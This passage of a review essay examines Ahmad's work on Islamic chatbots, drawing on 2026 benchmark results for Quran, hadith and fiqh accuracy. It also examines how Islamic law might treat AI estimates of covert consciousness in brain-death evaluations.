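The official systems in his survey suggest part of an answer. Dubai's "Virtual Ifta", launched in 2019, replied to a fixed set of common questions. If scholars approve such replies in advance, they are as responsible for them as for a printed pamphlet, and the main remaining risk is that the software matches a question to the wrong reply. Robots in Mecca's Grand Mosque can connect a pilgrim to a scholar by video, which leaves the hard cases to a person. The fatwa kiosks that Al-Azhar opened in Cairo in 2017, Ahmad's other early example of automation, had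 human staff. When an LLM writes a new answer to each question, no scholar has seen the ruling before the user does. Responsibility could then fall on whoever chose to offer rulings in that form, but someone would have to defend that position in Islamic law, and Ahmad only raises the question.

To address these worries, he recommends that chatbots quote scripture exactly, keep commentary separate from the text, and mark whether a hadith is authentic, good or weak. Every answer should cite a source the user can look up, or state that it has none. Where schools differ, the system should show the range of positions and label each one. Developers should test for anti-Muslim stereotypes, keep religious terms intact in translation, and disclose their models and training data. Boards of jurists should review updates and have a way to correct errors.

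Most of this is sensible, but some parts are easier to check than others. Software can compare a quoted verse with the standard text letter by letter. Deciding whether an answer fairly represents four schools takes scholarly judgment, and a board would have to make that judgment for far more answers than it could read. The board's membership would also determine which disagreements count as legitimate, so whoever appoints the board would in effect decide who speaks for Islam.

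To support the recommendation on stereotypes, Ahmad cites a 2021 study of GPT-3, which found that prompts about Muslims disproportionately produced associations with violence. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the finding is a good reason to test current systems but weak evidence of how they behave.

### What the 2026 evaluations found

Ahmad writes that LLMs "can easily hallucinate Quranic verses" and misquote the Prophet. He could cite few measurements to support this, and he lists the study he cites on chatbots' accuracy with Quranic interpretation as forthcoming. Several groups published evaluations later in 2026.

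The largest set of scores comes from *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. On the Quran, the models had to pick out a verse from its number, name the chapter a verse came from, or say how many verses a chapter has. Some questions asked for a verse that does not exist, and the right answer was that there is none. The hadith questions included filling in a missing word and grading a report's authenticity. For fiqh, the researchers used LLMs to extract rulings from an encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools and to write questions about them. A professor at Al-Azhar checked a sample of 213 and approved 207.

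| Model | Quran | Hadith | Fiqh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.6% | 90.8% | 72.7% |
| Fanar-Sadiq (Arabic, with retrieval) | 94.4% | 72.9% | 77.4% |
| Fanar (Arabic) | 56.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| ALLaM-7B (Arabic) | 43.2% | 70.9% | 64.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.4% | 41.6% | 45.2% |

So Ahmad's warning is much more serious for some systems than for others. The best models of early 2026 answered questions about the text of the Quran almost perfectly, at least when they could choose from four options. But the makers of religious apps don't always use the best models. Ahmad's table lists QuranGPT as running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which, when given a verse's number, picked the right text 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. QuranGPT may have changed models since, or may supply the verses to the model.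 If it does neither, its users would be better off with a general-purpose chatbot.

Training a model mainly on Arabic did not help much. ALLaM-7B got fewer than half of the Quran questions right. It is a smaller relative of the model behind HUMAIN Chat, the Saudi system that Ahmad presents as a leading state-backed example. Retrieval looks more promising. Fanar-Sadiq, which looks up texts, beat plain Fanar by 37 points on the Quran, 6 on hadith and 3 on fiqh, although the two may differ in other ways. This fits the idea that retrieval helps more with finding a passage than with reasoning about what it requires.

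These scores measure recognition, and a model that picks the right verse from four may still garble it in a free answer, which is how people use chatbots. For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 open-ended questions, such as what invalidates a prayer and what to do after missing one. They asked participants in Australia and the United Kingdom to put the questions to any chatbot they liked. The answers came from six systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

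The most common fault was incomplete citation. Chatbots attributed a report to one of the famous hadith collections without giving its number, or described a range of scholarly views without naming a scholar. They invented material only occasionally. Their answers were most reliable on Quranic interpretation and ethics, where scholars mostly agree, and weaker on fiqh.

This evidence is useful but rough. Akbar and colleagues based their conclusions on the five question sets with complete responses, 25 questions in all, and their summary describes citation faults with words like "common" and "frequent" instead of counts. Participants chose their own tools and wording, so comparisons between systems are unreliable. The paper also has sourcing errors of its own, and in one place credits the top *IslamicMMLU* score to Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of Gemini 3 Flash.

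Still, fabricating a verse is a more serious error than quoting a genuine hadith without its number, which only makes it harder to look up. A fabricated verse falsely attributes words to God, and a user may search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't exist. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models, particularly open-source ones, fabricated Quranic verses to justify their answers. Open models are also an obvious choice for small developers who cannot pay for a leading one. Ahmad is therefore right that fabrication happens, but "easily" is too strong for the best models, and nobody has yet measured how often the apps in his table do it.

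### Do the models hide disagreement?

The evaluations are less helpful on Ahmad's central worry. Akbar and colleagues found that chatbots' answers about music ranged from strict prohibition to conditional permission, which was the most common answer. But the researchers asked, "Is music allowed in Islam? Explain different opinions," so the results don't show whether the chatbots would mention several opinions without being told to.

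Abdelaal and colleagues separately scored 800 of their fiqh questions in which every option was correct according to one of the four schools and the question did not name a school. A model with no preference should choose each school about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash came close. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, but the researchers report that Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model whose preference stayed statistically significant after they corrected for testing 26 models. These results conflict. The chi-squared statistic, which grows as choices depart from an even split, was 16 for Opus but must have been at least 48 for GPT-5.1 if it answered all 800 questions.

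An even split is the wrong goal for a chatbot, even with the arithmetic fixed. A model could choose each school 25% of the time and still give every user a single ruling without mentioning the others. It would also give the same person a Hanafi ruling one day and a Maliki ruling another, which is the undisclosed blending of traditions that Ahmad warns against. A chatbot that always followed one school and told its users so would serve them better, even though it would fail this test.

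The top model's lowest fiqh score, 76.7%, was on questions about where the schools agree and differ. A chatbot would need to handle such questions to follow Ahmad's advice and show the range of opinion.

Two other benchmarks add evidence, but neither fills this gap. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) covers seven schools, including some beyond the four Sunni ones, but it tests models without retrieval, which many Islamic chatbots use. In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 3,465 questions from 35 works of classical scholarship and collected human scholars' answers to 148 of them for comparison. Their 772 open-ended questions, which come without a passage or answer options, are closer to real use. However, the fiqh questions come from six works, all in the Shafi'i tradition, so they cannot show how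 a model handles disagreement between schools.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could ask the chatbots in Ahmad's table ordinary questions on which the schools differ, without saying that they differ, and count how often the answers disclose the disagreement and attribute each view correctly.

### Access against authority

Ahmad gives the case both for and against Islamic chatbots. They lower barriers of language, money and access to institutions. This could matter a great deal to a convert in a town without a mosque, or to someone too ashamed to ask an imam a question. But the people who would gain most include those who cannot read Arabic, and the *IslamicMMLU* scores cover only Arabic. A model that reproduces a verse correctly in Arabic may still mistranslate it into Urdu.

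However, he fears that chatbots will weaken the role of scholars and replace deep study with quick simplifications. The harm comes from losing what scholars provide, such as knowledge of the questioner's circumstances and a name attached to the ruling. Scholars' loss of influence is not a harm in itself, and people also complained about it when cassettes spread.

It is also unclear whether chatbots take authority away from scholars in general. Akbar and colleagues noticed that different chatbots repeat the same verses, phrases and arguments, and suspect that the systems draw heavily on a few prominent websites, including IslamQA, SeekersGuidance and the Yaqeen Institute. If so, a handful of scholars who publish a lot online may be gaining influence, while users no longer see whose opinion they are reading. The Yaqeen Institute urges Muslims to shape AI before others decide how it represents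 them. That is reasonable, but it also favours organisations that already have large websites.

Wider access is probably worth the occasional error when someone wants to find a verse or learn the basics of fasting, because the answer is easy to check and scholars largely agree on it. The case is weaker for questions about divorce or inheritance, where schools differ, details change the ruling, and the person asking may act on a mistake before anyone notices it. Ahmad hopes that chatbots will assist scholars instead of displacing them, but he also speculates that AI "muftis" may soon issue rulings on a large scale.

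## AI detection of consciousness and the Islamic law of death

Ahmad's 2026 paper on brain death combines his hospital research with his interest in fiqh. He asks how Islamic law should treat software that estimates the chance that a patient whom doctors are about to declare dead still has some brain function. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the paper on its 2026 website, and the paper's footer places it in the conference proceedings. It may still have been a workshop paper, since the listing gives no session. One possible host was a workshop for Muslim researchers, which ICML's *The 6th Muslims in ML (MusIML) Workshop* (2026) describes as non-archival.

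### What the systems detect

Some patients who do not respond at the bedside can still follow instructions mentally, a condition specialists call cognitive motor dissociation, or covert consciousness. Ahmad begins with a 2006 case in which functional MRI (fMRI) showed a woman in a vegetative state changing her brain activity on command.

Machine learning can find such responses in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a procedure in which patients repeatedly hear commands to keep opening and closing a hand, or to stop. Researchers train a classifier to tell apart the recordings that follow each command. If it finds a systematic difference, they conclude that the patient is responding. The journal NEJM summarised a study in which an algorithm of this kind found responses in 16 of 104 people with recent brain injuries.

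Other systems give no commands and estimate consciousness from the recording alone. Ahmad's main example is *Adversarial AI reveals mechanisms and treatments for disorders of consciousness*, in which Toker, Zheng and colleagues trained neural networks on more than 680,000 ten-second recordings. He reports that one network's output correlated with standard bedside scales, with p-values below 0.0001. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the correlation does not show that the network is accurate enough to judge a single patient. Toker and colleagues' own aim was to simulate conscious and comatose brains and look for treatments.

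The field is smaller than Ahmad makes it look. He mentions a review that identified 49,417 candidate articles, but that review, *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* (Bonanno, Cardile and colleagues, 2025), kept only 21 of them.

He also writes that up to 14–25% of patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the newer name for the vegetative state, are covertly conscious. The upper figure is too high for that group. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 241 people who did not follow commands at the bedside and found hidden responses in 60 (25%). But 101 of the 241 were in a minimally conscious state, which means they already showed signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the other 140, who were in a coma or vegetative state,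 28 (20%) had hidden responses.

The true rate could be well above or below 20%. Results at the six research centres ranged from 2% to 45%, and many participants were atypical because they had survived for months and had access to a specialist centre. The tests also often miss awareness. Of 112 patients who *could* follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 showed a response on fMRI or EEG. Ahmad is therefore right that a negative result cannot rule out awareness. He calls a positive result strong evidence of awareness, but its strength depends on the analysis. *Comparison of EEG-Features and Classification Methods for Motor Imagery* recounts an early study whose positive findings disappeared when other researchers applied a suitable statistical test.

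All these patients are alive. Brain death is a separate diagnosis, the irreversible loss of all brain function, including that of the brainstem. Ahmad distinguishes the two but connects them by stating that researchers are increasingly evaluating consciousness-detection systems as confirmatory tests for brain death. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, but he gives no citation for it.

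### Islamic positions on brain death

A patient can meet the criteria for brain death while a ventilator supplies oxygen and the heart keeps beating. According to *Islamic Perspectives on Death by Neurologic Criteria* (Padela and Rashid, 2022), Islamic jurists agree that death is the departure of the soul from the body. They disagree about which physical signs, if any, show that the soul has left.

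One group accepts brain death as death. The Islamic Fiqh Academy of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an influential international council, ruled in 1986 that a person is legally dead once all brain function has irreversibly stopped and the brain has begun to disintegrate. The Fiqh Council of North America accepted brain death in 2018, with clinical safeguards.

A second group holds that a person whose heart is beating is alive. Rady and Verheijde argue in *Legislative Enforcement of Nonconsensual Determination of Neurological (Brain) Death in Muslim Patients* (2017) that brain death conflicts with the Quran's definition of death. Ahmad also places Grand Ayatollah Sistani in this group, along with many scholars of the Deobandi and Barelvi movements in South Asia.

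The third position Ahmad describes is deliberate agnosticism, the view that jurists should not issue a binding ruling because the Quran says people have been given little knowledge of the soul. He names nobody who holds it. Padela and Rashid give a different third position, "unstable life", in which a brain-dead patient counts as dead for some purposes and alive for others. According to *Brain Death in Islamic Ethico-Legal Deliberation* (Moosa, Arozullah and Padela, 2012), the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences compared brain death to such an intermediate state. Ahmad groups the organization with those who broadly accept brain death.

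The omission matters because unstable life is one of the positions that AI could affect most. For jurists who judge death by the heartbeat, a brain recording is irrelevant. An agnostic would not expect a recording to settle the question. But Rashid (2023), who defends organ retrieval on the basis of unstable life, applies the category to patients who are profoundly and irreversibly unconscious, so evidence of covert awareness would be a direct reason not to apply it.

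### Grades of certainty

Ahmad's own question is about proof. Islamic law grades knowledge by how certain it is, and he lists four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yaqin | Certainty | Doubt cannot overturn it |
| Zann ghalib | Dominant probability | Normally enough for most legal purposes |
| Shakk | Doubt | Suspends or blocks action |
| Wahm | Conjecture | None |

Facts with grave consequences, including death, require bayyina, or clear proof. Classical jurists took this to mean the testimony of qualified witnesses, while some modern scholars would include scientific evidence. When a doubt about whether someone is alive cannot be resolved, the principle of ihtiyat (precaution) requires the more protective conclusion. The patient therefore counts as alive until there is proof of death. Opponents of brain death already argue this way. *The moral code in Islam and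 organ donation in Western countries* quotes Kasule, a speaker at a 2012 seminar in Riyadh, who argued that the patient's life is a certainty and brain death only a doubt.

Ahmad's main precedent for a new kind of evidence is DNA testing. Islamic law establishes paternity through marriage, acknowledgment or witnesses, and a husband can dispute it through a procedure of mutual oaths. In 2002 the Muslim World League's fiqh council accepted that DNA tests give "certain or near-certain results", but ruled that they should support the traditional methods and not replace them. Some jurists wanted to admit DNA as independent proof, while others treated it only as qarina, or circumstantial evidence. Ahmad suggests a status similar to qarina for AI scores, and would expect similar conditions, such as authorised laboratories and repeated independent analyses.

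The precedent shows that jurists can admit a new method as evidence without letting it decide the case. As Ahmad notes, the oath procedure deliberately avoids biological certainty, so jurists restricted DNA for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. There is no obvious similar reason to restrict a test when doctors ask whether a patient has died. A weak AI score should have less authority in proving death than DNA has in the cases where jurists admit it, but even a weak score might justify delaying a declaration of death, because under ihtiyat an unresolved doubt is enough.

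### The 87% example

Ahmad imagines a system that evaluates a patient for brain death and gives an 87% probability that integrative brain function is irreversibly lost and a 13% probability of residual activity consistent with a minimally conscious state. He ranks this score above shakk but below bayyina. The score is more than bare doubt because it is reproducible and researchers have checked such systems against bedside scales. It is not yaqin because it is only a probability, no brain measurement can show whether the soul is present, and the training data come mostly from Europe and North America.

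Those reasons do not show that the score falls short of bayyina. Witnesses can lie or make mistakes, yet classical law accepted their testimony. Ahmad also never explains why 87% would not qualify as zann ghalib, which by his own account is enough for most legal purposes. He could answer that ihtiyat requires more when a life is at stake, but he would then need to say how much more. The Jordanian jurist Yasin, who took part in the early debates on brain death, held that medical and legal findings both rest on dominant probability.

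The standard, as Ahmad states it, may be impossible to meet. He writes that the possibility of remaining life must be "positively excluded", but a system that reports probabilities could hardly ever exclude it. A score of 99.9% would not be enough, and neither would any bedside examination with a known error rate. This problem is hard to see in the example because almost anyone, whatever their religion, would refuse to certify a death with a one-in-eight chance of being wrong.

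The 13% may also be misleading, because it depends on which patients the developers used to calibrate the system. Suppose they used patients in a coma or vegetative state, of whom 20% are covertly aware, as in Bodien and colleagues' sample. A score of 13% would then mean that the recording had *lowered* the probability of awareness, multiplying the odds by about 0.6 (from 0.25 to 0.15). If, for illustration, only one in 1,000 patients who reach the final stage of a brain death evaluation is aware, the same recording would imply a probability of about 0.06%. A system built for living patients with disorders of consciousness would therefore need recalibrating before doctors could use its scores in a brain death evaluation.

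Ahmad's most original claim is that putting a number on the doubt about whether a patient is aware makes it harder to justify withdrawing treatment. With only a vague clinical impression, a physician and a family can use their judgment, but once a system has logged a 13% probability of awareness, they have to explain why they did not take the more protective course. There is no existing doctrine on how to do this.

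He is right that a written number changes what people have to answer for, but the doubt existed before anyone measured it. If a 13% chance of awareness forbids withdrawal, it does so whether or not the doctor knows the figure. Otherwise hospitals could make withdrawal permissible by declining to run the test. A doctor who could not have known the figure is less to blame, however. Measurement can also reduce doubt, for example if a doctor's vague worry turns out to be a one in 10,000 chance.

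A bigger difficulty is that withdrawing treatment does not require proof of death. Padela and Rashid report a near-consensus, at least among Sunni jurists, that treatment may stop when a patient meets the criteria for brain death, though they disagree about whether that patient is dead. In a 2008 opinion, the Saudi judge Hani al-Jubayr required absolute certainty before declaring death, but allowed doctors to remove life support if all brain function had ceased and specialists saw no chance of its return.

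An AI score could still matter to these rulings by casting doubt on whether a patient meets their medical conditions. *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support?* reviews several of the rulings. Two councils require three expert physicians to confirm brain death, while the European Council for Fatwa and Research refers to the loss of perception. Credible evidence of awareness would count against withdrawal, especially under the European council's ruling. But the question would then be whether the patient can perceive or recover, which Ahmad's argument about the proof of death does not address.

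### The moment of death and the soul

In Islamic law, death happens at a moment, after which the marriage ends and the heirs inherit, but continuous monitoring produces a record that changes over time. Ahmad gives the example of a patient whose brain activity fluctuates at 11:00, appears flat at 14:00, and shows a possible response at 17:00.

Only the 17:00 reading is a real problem, since it suggests that a declaration at 14:00 would have been premature. Requiring a period without activity before the declaration would reduce this risk. Jurists have previously changed which signs of death they rely on. According to Padela and Rashid, people once looked for rigor mortis and decay, which appear well after the heart stops. In *Muslim Disquiet over Brain-Death*, Padela (2022) proposes treating death as a social construct, with criteria that depend on the purpose. The criteria for stopping treatment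 could then differ from those for inheritance.

Ahmad also argues that AI scores cannot be evidence about the soul. He compares the Quran's teaching on the soul with the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why brain activity produces experience at all.

This claim favors one Muslim view of the soul more than Ahmad suggests. Many jurists who accept brain death believe that the soul's presence has physical signs, including sentience and voluntary movement. A patient who imagines moving a hand on request seems to show sentience and an intention to move. For these jurists, a positive result on a reliable test of command-following would be some evidence that the soul is still there. Jurists who think the soul leaves no physical trace would agree with Ahmad, but they already declare death from heartbeat and breathing, without measuring the soul.

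### Guardians and preference predictors

Ahmad also objects to AI surrogates, which are meant to extend the patient's autonomy. He writes that Islamic law instead divides responsibility among a guardian (wali), a physician and, in complex cases, a jurist. The guardian must consider what the law requires and what serves the patient's welfare (maslaha), which a model trained on preferences is not designed to determine.

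This is a good reason not to treat a prediction as the decision, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because a patient's welfare depends partly on what the patient values or finds bearable. Where the law permits both continuing and stopping treatment, a guardian might reasonably want to know which the patient would have preferred. If a devout patient would have wanted to follow Islamic law, an accurate prediction would reflect that.

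Ahmad adds that every morally significant act must be traceable to a person who answers for it before God, and that algorithmic recommendations obscure who that person is. A guardian who consults software can remain responsible, as one who consults a doctor does. The risk of obscuring responsibility is greater if the hospital expects the guardian to agree with the software.

The objection also applies to his 2025 paper on fairness, which judged AI surrogates largely by whether they represent a patient's values faithfully. If the 2026 paper is right, a system could pass that test and still be the wrong guide for a Muslim guardian.

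### Ahmad's proposals

Ahmad asks machine-learning researchers to report how uncertain their systems are about patients near diagnostic boundaries, test the systems in Muslim-majority populations, and prefer models whose reasoning people can examine. He also asks them to state that they measure brain activity associated with consciousness, not consciousness itself. These changes would improve the research even for readers with no interest in Islamic law.

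He asks Islamic bioethicists to develop a doctrine of "computational bayyina", with rules for when a machine's output is sufficient and how much weight it carries. Some would doubt the need for one. Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, a former grand mufti of Egypt, considered establishing death a medical matter, which would leave doctors to assess AI scores. Ali Gomaa, another former grand mufti, insisted that religious scholars take part. In *The Death of Brain Death*, Hussain (2026) argues that brain death would become obsolete as a category if laboratories could grow organs for transplant. Doctors would again declare death by heartbeat and breathing, and would use brainstem tests only to help decide when to withdraw life support. An AI score would presumably have the same limited role.

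Ahmad limits his proposals to Sunni law because Shia authorities differ in important ways, including the weight they give to the heartbeat.

He also wants scholarly bodies to set up standing technical committees, because AI advances within weeks or months while the Fiqh Council of North America took two years to reach its 2018 ruling. The committees would be useful, but the difference in speed is smaller than it looks. One of his examples of rapid progress, the work of Toker and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and in a journal in 2026, so jurists who waited for the journal version would have had well over a year to prepare.
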